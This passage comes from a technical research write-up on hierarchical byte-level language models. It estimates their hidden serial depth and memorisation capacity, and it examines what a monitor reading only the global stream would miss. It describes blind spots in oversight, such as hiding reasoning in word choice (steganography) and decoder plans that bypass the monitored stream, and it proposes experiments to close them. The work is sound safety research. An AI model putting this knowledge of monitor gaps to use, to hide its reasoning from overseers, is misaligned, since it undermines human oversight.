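After 8,192 bytes, the state of a recurrent layer in H-Net's or Bolmo's decoder has gone through 8,192 updates, each applied to the result of the one before. This looks like a very long chain of hidden computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' general bound for recurrent networks accordingly grows in proportion to the length of the text. At each step, a path can go up a layer or sideways to the next byte, so a four-layer decoder would have paths of about 8,200 steps.

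For the layers in H-Net and Bolmo, this overstates the depth enormously. In the simplified form given earlier, the update is $S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$. Writing out all the updates up to byte $t$ gives

$$S_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r\Big)\, v_s k_s^{\top}$$

The state is a weighted sum of contributions from the individual bytes. The layer computes each contribution $v_s k_s^{\top}$ and each factor $f_r$ from the vectors of the layer below, not the state, so no contribution depends on an earlier one. A circuit can therefore combine neighbouring bytes in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 13 rounds for 8,192 bytes. By comparison, the sum in attention over 512 bytes takes nine rounds.

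Sheffield and colleagues apply this argument to Mamba, the family that includes H-Net's Mamba-2 layers. They count such models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers, even though the models run one step at a time in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusion, because it also uses the shallowest circuit and their larger figure is only an upper bound. H-Net's smoothing of the global outputs is also a linear recurrence and adds similarly little depth.

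These linear layers are easy to run in parallel because what they write into their state doesn't depend on what the state already holds, but this also limits what they can compute. Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups, and the text lists swaps. "Swap 1 and 2" moves the ball only if it is under cup 1 or cup 2, so to track the ball, what a layer writes would have to depend on its current state. A linear layer can record that a swap occurred, and it can fade or erase what it has stored. But $f_t$ is a single number that shrinks everything in a head's state equally, so it can't exchange one item for another. The next layer can use the record, so each additional layer allows one more step that depends on earlier results, and four layers allow only a few.

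Recurrent layers are also worse than attention at following pointers. Sanford and colleagues prove that to follow $k$ hops in a text of length $N$, a recurrent network, including Mamba, needs either at least $k$ layers or a state of size at least proportional to $N/k^6$. Attention needs only about $\log_2 k$ layers. A recurrent layer reads the text once, from start to end, so what it stores can't depend on a question that comes later.

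However, the proof barely constrains models of realistic size. With five hops and 8,192 bytes, $N/k^6$ is about 0.5, while each of Bolmo's recurrent layers stores over half a million numbers. The proof shows how the difficulty grows with very long texts, but not that Bolmo's decoder would fail at five hops. The decoder should be able to answer Ida's question. One layer's state could hold "red" under the key "Ida", and the next layer's could hold the pear under "red", which leaves two layers to prepare the keys and produce the byte.

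DeltaNet layers, a more powerful kind of recurrent layer, can selectively rewrite part of their state. A variant appears in Kimi-K3, a recent open model. Sheffield and colleagues find that DeltaNet layers can also run largely in parallel, but with a greater increase in depth than Mamba's. For this reason, they consider Kimi-K3 somewhat more worrying than an ordinary transformer. A hierarchical model with such layers in its decoder would need a separate assessment.

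Feeding the decoder's last vector back into the encoder in place of the chosen byte would be a much larger change. The model could then run through all 39 layers 1,000 times, for example, and do 39,000 layers of sequential computation without writing any readable text. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, has ordinary language models reason in this way. BLT, H-Net and Bolmo don't have such a connection.

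### Working notes in the text

The byte-level modules can still extend their reasoning without limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them again. After writing "red box", the model no longer needs to work out what Ida owns, so it can use all its layers for the next hop. A shallow network can therefore solve a long problem in short steps.

Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can follow $k$ pointers by writing about $k$ intermediate symbols, but can't do it with fewer than $k$ unless it is very large. Merrill and Sabharwal add that writing only a few symbols helps little. If the number of symbols grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, a network of fixed depth stays within the same theoretical limits as one that writes nothing, whereas a network whose depth grows at that rate can exceed them. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and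 Latent Thought* describes written reasoning as inherently sequential and hidden computation as efficient at parallel work. A shallow decoder needs the most help with long chains of dependent steps, so it would have to write many intermediate symbols.

Anyone can see these notes. The decoder can use a note before the global network receives it, though only within the current patch. Repetitive text can make a patch long, but such predictable text has little room for notes.

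A model could in principle hide intermediate results in its choice of words while the text still reads normally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a transformer specifically to do this would eventually work. They also point to tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to succeed had difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor. Text also has little room for hidden results. Singling out one city among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which at H-Net XL's 0.728 bits per byte is about 14 bytes of text, even if the model used every free choice of wording for the code. A long calculation would need many such results. A decoder with four to six layers would have to choose words that fit both the code and the visible text while doing the reasoning itself.

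## How much memorized text and fact could the byte-level modules hold?

The seven byte-level layers of BLT 8B could store roughly 35 to 63 megabytes of information, about 2% of what its global network could store (arithmetic). But the encoder also reads from the hash n-gram tables, which contain 3.84 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as those layers have. The tables can hold a lot of information about short strings, but they have no entries for strings longer than eight bytes, so they can't supply a fact that depends on a whole sentence without further computation by the layers.

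### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a transformer can store. They trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, employer and other details. Because they drew these details at random from known lists, they could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained and how many of those a model had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

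Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured memorization with random strings. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Their models memorized more as the training data grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2-bit figure is probably the better guide to usable facts, and the 3.6-bit figure to text stored word for word.

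The table applies both figures to the layers of four models, leaving out lookup tables. All storage values are arithmetic.

| Part of the model | Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 8B, byte-level layers | 140M | 35 MB | 63 MB |
| BLT 8B, global network | 6.4B | 1.6 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Bolmo 7B, byte-level layers | 0.67B | 170 MB | 300 MB |
| H-Net XL, byte-level layers | 54M | 14 MB | 24 MB |
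| LOCAL64, byte-level modules | 24M | 6 MB | 11 MB |

Even 35 megabytes, or 280 million bits, could store 28 million birthplaces, not counting the people's names, because picking one birthplace out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits. For verbatim text, a model needs to store only what it can't already predict. If that comes to one bit per byte, 63 megabytes would hold about 500 megabytes of text, or some 1,000 books. BLT 8B trained on 4.5 trillion bytes, so at that rate its byte-level layers could memorize at most about one byte in 9,000.

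The real amounts are probably much smaller. The byte-level layers also need their parameters for spelling, grammar and converting global outputs into bytes. Most facts on the web don't appear 1,000 times, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in junk text reduces storage further. Both measurements come from complete networks that had nothing else to learn. A small decoder attached to a much larger global network would probably store less, because storing a fact that the global network already supplies does little to reduce the training loss.

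### How the encoder looks up a string

The hash n-gram tables give the encoder a second kind of storage. At each byte, the encoder takes the strings of three to eight bytes that end there, finds a row for each one and adds the vectors in those rows to the byte's own embedding:

$$e_i = x_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n\big[\text{Hash}(b_{i-n+1}, \dots, b_i) \bmod R\big]$$

Here $b_i$ is the byte at position $i$, $x_i$ is its embedding, $E_n$ is the table for strings of length $n$, and $R$ is the number of rows. Pagnoni and colleagues then divide the sum by seven, the number of vectors in it.

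Suppose the text ends in "by Mozart". At the "t", the six strings are "art", "zart", "ozart", "Mozart", " Mozart" with the space before it, and "y Mozart". A fixed formula turns each of them into a large number:

$$\text{Hash}(b_{i-n+1}, \dots, b_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} b_{i-j+1}\, a^{\,j-1}$$

where $a$ is a ten-digit prime number. The bytes for "t", "r" and "a" have the values 116, 114 and 97, so the hash of "art" is $116 + 114a + 97a^2$. With $a$ = 1,000,000,007 and 500,000 rows, the remainder is 5,667, and "art" gets row 5,667. (The released code orders the bytes differently, so its row numbers differ.)

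Training changes the vectors in the rows but not the rule that assigns strings to rows. With a fixed rule, the model doesn't need to list the strings, but unrelated strings share rows. There are 16.8 million possible strings of three bytes and about 18 billion billion of eight. Most never occur in text, but if the training text contained a billion different eight-byte strings, an average of 2,000 would share each row.

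Training updates a row every time one of its strings occurs, so common strings influence it most. A rare string may therefore get a vector shaped mainly by other strings. Using six string lengths partly offsets this, because two unrelated strings that share a row in one table will usually have different rows in the others. Still, the tables are poorly suited to storing exact copies of rare text.

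### Six tables of half a million rows

Pagnoni and colleagues write that all BLT models use 500,000 hashes, which could mean 500,000 rows in total or 500,000 for each string length. The code that Meta released settles this. It creates a separate table for each length, and every table has the full number of rows and the full width of the encoder. The documentation from Hugging Face gives the default as 500,002 rows with one hash function. For the 8B model, which has an encoder width of 1,280, this makes

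$$6 \times 500{,}000 \times 1{,}280 = 3.84 \text{ billion numbers}$$

Minixhofer and colleagues count 10.55 billion parameters in total, which supports the result. The ordinary layers account for 6.58 billion and six tables for 3.84 billion, which leaves 0.13 billion for cross-attention and smaller parts. With a single table, the total would be a little over 7 billion.

The embedding tables greatly increase the byte-level modules' share of the parameters. The table below gives this share for all five sizes of BLT, calculated from the published dimensions and excluding cross-attention.

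| Model | Byte-level layers | N-gram tables | Global network | Local share without tables | Local share with tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 400M | 57M | 2.3B | 0.47B | 11% | 83% |
| BLT 1B | 125M | 3.1B | 1.3B | 9% | 72% |
| BLT 2B | 125M | 3.1B | 2.0B | 6% | 61% |
| BLT 4B | 125M | 3.1B | 4.1B | 3% | 44% |
| BLT 8B | 140M | 3.8B | 6.4B | 2% | 38% |

The model called 400M has about 2.8 billion parameters, most of them in its tables. The tables grow only with the encoder's width, so their share falls as the global network gets larger. For each byte, BLT 8B reads only six table rows, which hold 7,680 numbers, or 1/500,000 of the tables' total.

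At 2 bits per number, the tables of BLT 8B could store almost a gigabyte, more than half the estimate for its global network. This figure is much less reliable than the estimates for layers, because neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Morris and colleagues derived their figures from hash tables of this kind, and a row can help only when one of its strings has just appeared. Many rows may also hold little useful information because their strings are rare or have nothing in common.

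### What the tables add to prediction

Pagnoni and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter BLT models on 100 billion bytes with tables of different sizes. The results are in bits per byte.

| String lengths | Rows per length | Wikipedia | Web pages | Code | Training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tables | – | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.506 | 0.850 |
| 6 to 8 | 100,000 | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.499 | 0.842 |
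| 3 to 5 | 100,000 | 0.859 | 0.855 | 0.491 | 0.837 |
| 3 to 8 | 100,000 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.486 | 0.833 |
| 3 to 8 | 200,000 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.481 | 0.830 |
| 3 to 8 | 400,000 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.478 | 0.826 |

The largest tables lower the loss by 7% on Wikipedia but by only 3% on the training mix. Wikipedia is full of names and set phrases, so stored strings should be especially useful there. The improvement is modest for tables that contain about 2.5 billion numbers, compared with 1.4 billion parameters in all the model's layers (arithmetic).

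Short strings help more than long ones. With the same number of rows, the tables for three to five bytes lower the Wikipedia loss by 0.033 and those for six to eight bytes by 0.019. The tables seem to be most useful for recognizing common word parts, since memorized phrases should favor the longer strings. However, the long strings are also at a disadvantage because many more of them share each row. In line with this, doubling the rows from 100,000 to 200,000 improves the Wikipedia result slightly more for the long strings (0.011) than for the short ones (0.009).

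Pagnoni and colleagues also tried giving the most frequent strings their own rows and hashing only the rest. At the same total size, this changed the loss on the training mix by at most 0.003, and results on Wikipedia were usually slightly worse than with hashing everything. Sharing rows evidently does little harm to common strings.

In the 8B model, reducing the tables from 500,000 to 300,000 rows per string length changed the loss by only 0.001. That removes 1.5 billion parameters (arithmetic), so most of them can't have been contributing much. However, the comparison was made after 15,000 training steps, when the model had seen about 240 billion bytes, or 5% of the full run. Rows for rare strings had received little training by then and might become more useful later.

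The tables also work outside hierarchical models. Wang and colleagues added them to their flat byte models, together with a training method in which the model at first predicts several bytes at once. The combination improved byte models more than tokenizer-based ones, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tables.

### Token vectors in Bolmo and other n-gram memories

Bolmo has a single table with exact entries, the input vectors of Olmo 3. At each byte it adds the vector of the longest token that ends there:

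$$e_i = E_{\text{byte}}(x_i) + E_{\text{token}}(\text{longest token ending at } i)$$

The model adds the vector for " Mozart" at the final "t" if that token is on the list; otherwise, the longest match might be only "art". The table of token vectors has 0.4 billion parameters, which works out to roughly 100,000 rows. Each token has its own row, tokens can be longer than eight bytes, and the vectors already contain whatever Olmo 3 learned about each token. At 2 bits per parameter, the table could store about 100 megabytes.

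A larger encoder can generally replace this table, so the table probably helps mostly by recognizing words, which ordinary layers can also learn, rather than by storing many facts held nowhere else. Minixhofer and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that larger embedding tables improve a model without slowing it down. Another way to add storage with little extra computation is a mixture of experts, a feed-forward step split into many parts, of which the model uses only a few at a time. Minixhofer and colleagues did not try this in Bolmo's encoder, but Wang and colleagues found that it improved flat byte models. Future byte-level modules could therefore store far more than today's without much more computation.

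DeepSeek's Engram, presented in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026), applies hashed n-gram tables to a tokenizer-based model. It looks up strings of two or three tokens and adds the resulting vectors inside the main network, where a learned gate can weaken any that don't fit the context. DeepSeek reports that a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram did better on tests of reasoning as well as knowledge than a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation without it. DeepSeek's explanation is that the lookups relieve the early layers of reassembling familiar phrases.

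BLT's tables have no such gate, so the same eight bytes always produce the same vector, whatever the surrounding text. The encoder's layer has to determine which parts of that vector are relevant. Engram's success suggests that n-gram tables can support factual knowledge when the main network controls their use, but it is weak evidence that BLT's tables do the same for a small encoder and decoder.

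### Finishing a string and recalling a fact

After "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozar", the next byte is almost certainly "t". The last eight bytes, "us Mozar", are enough to predict it. A row in the table could store a vector that raises the probability of "t", and the skip path could carry that vector to the decoder. The byte-level modules can complete many names and set phrases this way without the global network.

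In "Mozart was born in ", the last eight bytes are "born in ", which could follow anyone's name, so none of the six rows at this position identifies the person. To continue the sentence, the model has to combine "born" with a name that ended 13 bytes earlier. Attention in the decoder easily reaches that far, but the model must also have stored the fact somewhere.

The decoder could store some memorized text and facts. Its feed-forward layers contain about 79 million parameters, two thirds of its total, which works out to a capacity of about 20 megabytes at 2 bits per parameter. That would be enough for many well-known facts. However, the transplant of Llama 3.1's weights into BLT suggests that performance on knowledge tests comes mainly from the global network.

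The other possible place is the table row for the name. When the encoder reads the "t" of "Mozart", it adds the rows for "Mozart" and " Mozart", and training could have put information about Salzburg into them. A decoder layer at the end of the sentence could then retrieve that information by attention. Pagnoni and colleagues don't report any test of whether BLT does this. The rows also feed into the patch vectors, so a fact stored there is available to the global network too.

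The tables can fail to distinguish two names even when no unrelated strings share a row. "Johann Sebastian Bach" and "Johann Christian Bach" both end in "ian Bach", so the encoder gets the same six rows for both at the final "h". Its attention layer could use the earlier letters to tell them apart, but the tables can't hold separate facts about the two men at that position. Facts that require several steps are harder still, because the model has to work out which name to look up before that name's rows can help.

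### A byte model and its token twin

Maliyawala and Lisal compared spelling and factual recall in LOCAL64 and a token-based twin, which they made as similar as possible. The twin has the same 26-layer main network but reads tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000. Both models trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, with nearly the same computation per byte. LOCAL64 is slightly larger, with 351 million parameters to the twin's 336 million.

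The results below are percentages of correct answers. In the fact test, fact200, the models wrote answers to 200 questions after seeing a few examples. In LAMBADA, they had to give the last word of a passage. CharBench has 12 kinds of character task, such as counting letters or reversing a word.

| Test | LOCAL64 | Token twin | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fact200 | 7.0 | 16.5 | yes |
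| LAMBADA | 23.6 | 24.0 | no |
| CharBench, a few examples in the prompt | 20.8 | 17.8 | no |
| CharBench, after extra training on the tasks | 53.7 | 40.0 | yes |

On fact200, LOCAL64 answered 14 questions correctly and its twin 33 (calculated from the percentages). The additional parameters in the byte-level modules gave LOCAL64 no advantage in recalling facts. Its advantage with characters appeared only after both models had trained on 200 examples of each task.

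Maliyawala and Lisal suggest that a model learns facts about a name from fewer examples when the name consists of whole word fragments, but they did not test this. LOCAL64 may also have made more spelling mistakes, since an answer counts only if every letter is right. But the models did equally well on LAMBADA, which also requires an exactly spelled word, so this explanation is less likely.

The fixed patches may be part of the problem. Depending on where it starts, "Mozart" reaches the global network as "Moza|rt", "M|ozar|t", "Mo|zart" or "Moz|art", with neighbouring letters filling the incomplete patches. LOCAL64's encoder sees only one patch at a time and has no n-gram table, so it can't map these splits to the same name. The global network has to learn that mapping, which probably leaves it with fewer useful examples of each fact. BLT's encoder reads across patch borders and has the tables,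 so this should be less of a problem for BLT.

Maliyawala and Lisal trained each model only once, at one size and with one token list. Their statistical test accounts for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs. The initial values in LOCAL64's byte embeddings were also typically 50 times as large as those in the twin's token embeddings. The training text was only 10 billion bytes, and most facts appear in it only a few times, so the result is better evidence of how quickly the models learn facts than of how many they could eventually hold.

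The gap may not persist in larger models with n-gram tables. Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT 8B and a tokenizer-based model of the same size on the same number of bytes. BLT scored 57.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the other model scored 58.1%. On CUTE, a test of spelling and text manipulation, BLT scored 54.1% and the other model 27.5%. MMLU is easier than fact200 for a model with partial knowledge, because the model only has to choose among given answers. BLT also differs from LOCAL64 in its patches, size, training data and n-gram tables, so the comparison can't show which of these narrowed the gap.

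## What would a monitor that reads only the global stream miss?

A global-stream monitor is a probe or other tool used to infer what a model is doing from the global stream alone. It would certainly miss the decoder's choice of bytes within the current patch, and it would probably miss how the model completes many familiar strings. It is unlikely to miss a long plan altogether. Nobody seems to have measured how much it would miss of the context that bypasses the global network.

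### For and against reading only the global stream

In BLT 8B, a text of 10,000 bytes works out to about 2,200 patches, so a monitor that reads the global stream has about 2,200 positions to read instead of 10,000. The patch vectors pass through 32 of the model's 39 layers, and those 32 perform about 91% of the computation. If the model works something out in many steps, most of those steps have to happen in these layers. Existing tools for reading hidden vectors also mostly expect one vector per word or word fragment, and patches are closer to that than single bytes are.

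A monitor also rarely works alone, because people or other models can read the text as it appears. Content missing from the global stream therefore matters in practice only if it is also missing from the text.

The global network finishes each output before the decoder writes the bytes that depend on it. A monitor that reads only the global stream therefore has access to information the decoder uses to choose those bytes, but not to the choice itself. It also misses any information that reaches the decoder without passing through the global network.

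The delay depends on how the model generates text. In a French-to-English test by Kallini and colleagues, a BLT with about 1 billion parameters ran its global network 250 times while writing 512 bytes, or about once every two bytes. BLT-D, the variant that fills in whole blocks, ran it 32 times with 16-byte blocks. Its translations were also worse, scoring 25.6 instead of 33.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. BLT-D still computes a vector for every patch, but only after it has written the whole block. A monitor meant to stop a sentence midway would therefore get its readings in batches, up to 16 bytes late.

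### What researchers have examined so far

No published study appears to have probed the byte-level modules or patch vectors of BLT, H-Net or Bolmo to find what information they encode, or to have tested a monitor on such a model. The most closely related studies examine outputs, patch boundaries or a different kind of network.

Hwang and colleagues list interpretability among H-Net's benefits, by which they mean that the learned boundaries tend to enclose meaningful units. This is evidence about where the model places boundaries, but it doesn't show what the vectors contain. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on individual bytes in BLT and H-Net, which requires only the models' predictions. They examined the internals only of their own flat byte model, by tracing attention and averaging vectors in some of the layers.

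The most informative results come from letting BLT's decoder draft past the patch boundary and having the full model check the draft. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Kallini and colleagues report how many drafted bytes the full model accepted in the French-to-English test.

| Length of draft | Drafted bytes accepted | Accepted bytes per draft (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | 96.8% | 3.9 |
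| 8 bytes | 91.1% | 7.3 |
| 16 bytes | 76.9% | 12.3 |

With the longest drafts, the decoder wrote about 12 bytes in a row exactly as the full model would have. Ordinary BLT would have run its global network about six times over those bytes (calculated). So the decoder can often write two or three English words without an update to the global stream.

A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the words came from the decoder or from the last global output. The model also wrote 512 bytes each time, more than most single sentences need, so some of the accepted bytes may belong to easier text that followed the translation.

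### Four kinds of content

A monitor that reads only the global stream is certain to miss the final choice of bytes within a patch at the moment it happens. That choice can be important, since a single byte separates "now" from "not" and a dose of 10 from one of 90. But the gap lasts only until the patch ends, which takes at most eight bytes in the models of Kallini and colleagues. The loss is serious only for a monitor that has to act before the text appears.

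**String completions.** When the model completes a string, the monitor would probably miss much of the mechanism but little of the content. According to Wang and colleagues, BLT 1B has a loss of at most 0.001 bits on about a quarter of all bytes, which means that it gave the correct byte a probability of at least 99.9%. Many of these bytes are presumably the ends of words and set phrases, which the n-gram tables and a few layers can supply. Entropy patching makes the problem somewhat worse, because predictable text gets long patches and so the fewest readings. The completed string is still visible in the output, so the gap matters mainly to someone who wants to know whether the model memorized a passage or composed it, for example in a dispute over copied text. The n-gram tables and the decoder are obvious places to look for that evidence, and the global stream alone would be a poor guide.

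**Context carried by the bypass.** This is the hardest of the four to judge. Much of the information that bypasses the global network probably also enters it, because the same encoder supplies both paths. Hwang and colleagues describe H-Net's encoder as both preserving fine detail for the decoder and compressing the input for the main network. A name or a change of language in the last few sentences should therefore also leave traces in the patch vectors. But anything the decoder itself infers from this context has no copy in the global stream. In the example of Ida's red box, the global stream could contain both facts while only the decoder connects them. Such inferences would usually be small and close to the surface of the text, but whether trained decoders make many of them is unknown.

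What the monitor misses also depends on the design. In LOCAL64, Maliyawala and Lisal give the decoder the global output and its own embeddings of the preceding bytes, but no encoder vectors. Each of the decoder's two layers has an attention window of 64 bytes, so together they can reach 127 bytes back. The bypass therefore carries only raw text, which the monitor's users can also read, and they miss only what the decoder's two layers compute from it.

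A monitor that can interpret the vectors in the global stream should find at least traces of multi-step plans there. A plan for a paragraph or a program has to guide many patches, so the global network would have to help carry it out. The decoder alone is probably too shallow for plans of more than two or three steps.

Experiments with long patches support this. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with fixed 16-byte patches, in which most bytes depend on a global output that is many bytes old. It solved 18.2% of MBPP programming tasks. A version with "scratchpads", extra runs of the global network partway through a patch, solved 27.5%, and the average on eight multiple-choice tests rose from 48.0% to 54.2%. If the decoder could do the planning itself, a more recent global output should have helped much less. Part of the gain may come from the computation that scratchpads add, but at equal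 training compute, models with scratchpads still predicted at least as well as models without them in three of the four kinds of patching tested.

A monitor that reads only the stored patch vectors would also miss the intermediate results in scratchpads. The global network computes these results, but the model discards them after use and keeps only the finished patch vectors.

### What training favours

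Whether the decoder takes over work from the global network depends on what lowers the training loss. A related problem is well known from variational autoencoders. These are networks in which an encoder condenses a text or image $x$ into a latent vector $z$, and a decoder reconstructs $x$ from it. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

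The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution from which the encoder draws $z$ for this text, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution used for all texts. KL measures how far apart the two are. It is zero only when $z$ reveals nothing about the text, so it penalizes every bit of information that $z$ carries.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained a variational autoencoder with a recurrent decoder that could also see the preceding words. The KL term in the loss fell to almost zero because the decoder had learned to ignore the latent vector and write sentences as an ordinary language model does. They got the decoder to use the vector by gradually increasing the weight on the KL term during training and by hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder.

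Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) explained why this happens in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*. The decoder doesn't use $z$ for anything it can predict without it, because using $z$ adds a penalty to the training loss. They exploited this by limiting an image decoder to a small neighbourhood of pixels, so that the decoder modelled the fine texture and the latent vector held the overall structure of the image.

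A hierarchical byte model has a similar division between a decoder that can read recent text and a vector that summarizes a longer stretch. If the decoder already predicts a byte well from the bytes before it, training creates little pressure to put the same information into the global output. In an extreme example, a MegaByte without its global network, trained with the same compute, predicted images almost as well as the full model, at 3.181 bits per byte instead of 3.158. The image patches were 192 bytes long, so the local network could read a good deal of the picture without the global network.

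On scientific papers, by contrast, the loss doubled from 0.687 to 1.373 bits per byte without the global network. MegaByte's text patches are only eight bytes long, so its local network depends on the global output for nearly everything. BLT's decoder has a much longer context and would presumably lose less. Still, it would be surprising if a language model of this kind learned not to use its global network.

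The main reason is that these models have no counterpart to the second term of the autoencoder's loss, which penalizes information in the latent vector. An autoencoder's total loss rises if the latent vector reduces reconstruction error by one bit but adds two bits to that penalty. BLT and H-Net train almost entirely on prediction loss, so using the global output lowers the loss whenever it improves prediction, even slightly. The global network has also already run by the time the decoder starts, so ignoring its output would save no computation.

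The two kinds of vector also differ in content. An autoencoder's encoder reads the sentence that the decoder has to produce, so $z$ gives the decoder information about its target. The global network reads only earlier text, and the decoder can read the most recent part of that text directly. For anything within the decoder's reach, the global output provides the results of more computation but no new information. After training, the decoder should therefore handle spelling and set phrases, while the global network handles whatever requires many layers or distant text.

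Facts that a few layers can retrieve from nearby text could end up in the global stream, outside it, or both, since training doesn't penalize duplication. This makes even a positive finding ambiguous, because a monitor might find "pear" in the global stream while the decoder takes it from the bypass.

### When the content is there but a probe doesn't find it

A monitor can also miss content that is present in the global stream, and reading more of the model does not necessarily fix this. A probe, usually a small classifier trained to recognize some property from hidden vectors, detects only what it was trained to detect. The "logit lens" needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to a vector from an earlier layer to see which words that vector makes most likely. BLT's patch vectors have no output layer of their own, so the logit lens cannot be applied to them directly.

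Such tools can also mislead in image models, which divide their input into patches too. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines vision transformers, which classify pictures. In many of them, the patches that showed an elephant scored lower for "elephant" when decoded than the other patches did, or the decoded patches made no sense. The paper also constructs a simple task that a one-layer transformer can solve optimally in infinitely many ways. Which solution a model learns, and whether anyone can read it, depends on details such as the training loss and the data.

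Conversely, some vectors seem unreadable until someone tries a better tool. *LatentLens* (2026) studies language models that receive images as a series of patch vectors. Its method compares each patch vector with vectors the model produces for words in context, and describes the patch by the closest matches. For a patch showing part of a church tower, the method returned phrases such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer, while the logit lens gave a few usable words at a late layer.

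Both results show that a failed probe is weak evidence that the content is missing, though neither concerns text patches. Bolmo would be a sensible model for trying the second approach, because researchers could compare its patch vectors with Olmo 3's token vectors for the same text. Further training may have moved the two sets of vectors apart, so they may not match closely.

Engels and colleagues distinguish between understanding snapshots of a model's state and reconstructing from them how the model reached its output. A monitor that uses a probe to read "Mozart" reliably from the global stream has done the first, but showing that the decoder used this information requires an experiment.

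### Reading the byte level too

The simplest remedy is to read the byte-level vectors as well, which takes little computation. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per number. In BLT 8B, a probe on every byte-level layer would take about 18,000 operations per byte of text, and a probe on every global layer would take about 58,000. The model uses about 3.1 billion operations per byte, so all the probes together would add roughly 0.002% (all figures calculated from the model's dimensions).

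Storing the vectors for later study takes more effort. At 16 bits per number, a 10,000-byte text would produce about 580 megabytes of global vectors and 180 megabytes of byte-level ones, so storing both would take less than a third more space than storing the global vectors alone.

The difference is larger if the monitor is a language model that reads one vector at a time. A 100-million-parameter monitor would add 1.4% to BLT 8B's computation if it read one vector per patch and 6.4% if it read one per byte. These figures are calculated and exclude attention. Even a 6.4% increase is acceptable for most uses.

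False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose a probe raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 readings. Over a 10,000-byte text, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2.2% with one reading per patch and 9.5% with one per byte. Neighbouring byte vectors are similar, so their errors would tend to occur together, and the real increase would probably be smaller. Byte-level probes would also need labelled training examples, which nobody seems to have published for these models.

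### Narrowing the bypass

Designers can instead leave less for a monitor to miss by confining the decoder to one patch, as in the basic form of MegaByte and in *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025). This restriction didn't hurt MegaByte on text. On scientific papers, it scored 0.678 bits per byte with the restriction and 0.687 when its local network could attend across patch borders (lower is better). On images, the restriction raised the loss from 3.158 to 3.259. This is one small experiment with fixed patches, but it suggests that a text model may not need much of a bypass around the global stream. LOCAL64 is a compromise between the two designs that uses raw bytes from a short window. Maliyawala and Lisal didn't vary the length of the window or the number of decoder layers, so it is unknown how much those limits hurt performance.

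A narrower bypass would not give the monitor access to choices within a patch. Shorter patches would help, as would the scratchpads of Zheng and colleagues. After training, operators can still change how often the scratchpads run. In tests on code, scratchpads raised the computation per byte by 23% to 57%, depending on the kind of patching. The monitor would get more frequent readings from a model that also performs better.

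### Swapping global outputs between texts

Experiments on a trained model could show which route a piece of information takes. One good candidate is to run the model on two texts and give the decoder the global outputs from the wrong one. (Researchers call this activation patching, a name that has nothing to do with patches of bytes.)

Suppose text A says that Ida's box holds a pear and text B that it holds a lime. The texts are otherwise identical, and both end with "Ida's box holds a ". The experimenter runs the decoder on the bytes of A, but with the global outputs from B at every position. If the next byte is "l", the decoder relied on the global stream. If it is "p", the decoder took the answer from the text it can see directly. A number between these outcomes is more informative than a single letter:

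$$s = \frac{\log p(\text{l} \mid A, G_B) - \log p(\text{l} \mid A, G_A)}{\log p(\text{l} \mid B, G_B) - \log p(\text{l} \mid A, G_A)}$$

The first symbol in each condition is the text that the byte-level modules process, and $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the global outputs for the two texts. The global outputs account for nearly all of the difference between the texts when $s$ is near 1, and the bypass accounts for nearly all of it when $s$ is near 0.

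In LOCAL64, a fact stated more than 127 bytes earlier can reach the decoder only through the global outputs, so $s$ should be close to 1. If it isn't, something is wrong with the experiment. When the fact is closer to the end, it can reach the decoder by either route, and the result becomes informative. LOCAL64 suits this experiment because its weights are public and its patches have a fixed length, so two texts of equal length are always divided in the same places. With BLT and H-Net, the experimenter would have to choose texts for which this is true.

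A swap between conflicting texts shows which route determines the output when the two disagree, but the other route might still be enough by itself. To test whether the bypass is sufficient, the experimenter can take the global outputs from a third text that mentions no fruit and check whether the decoder still writes "pear". This is also safer than replacing the global outputs with zeros, which the decoder would never have received in training. Engels and colleagues similarly warn that unusual replacement values may have made an intervention in their own tests look more damaging than it was.

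The same procedure works for all four kinds of content. For string completions, the two texts could lead up to different familiar phrases with the same last few words. For plans, they could set different goals early in a long passage. A low $s$ on plans would be the most worrying result, because it would mean the decoder was following something that a global-stream monitor could not have read.
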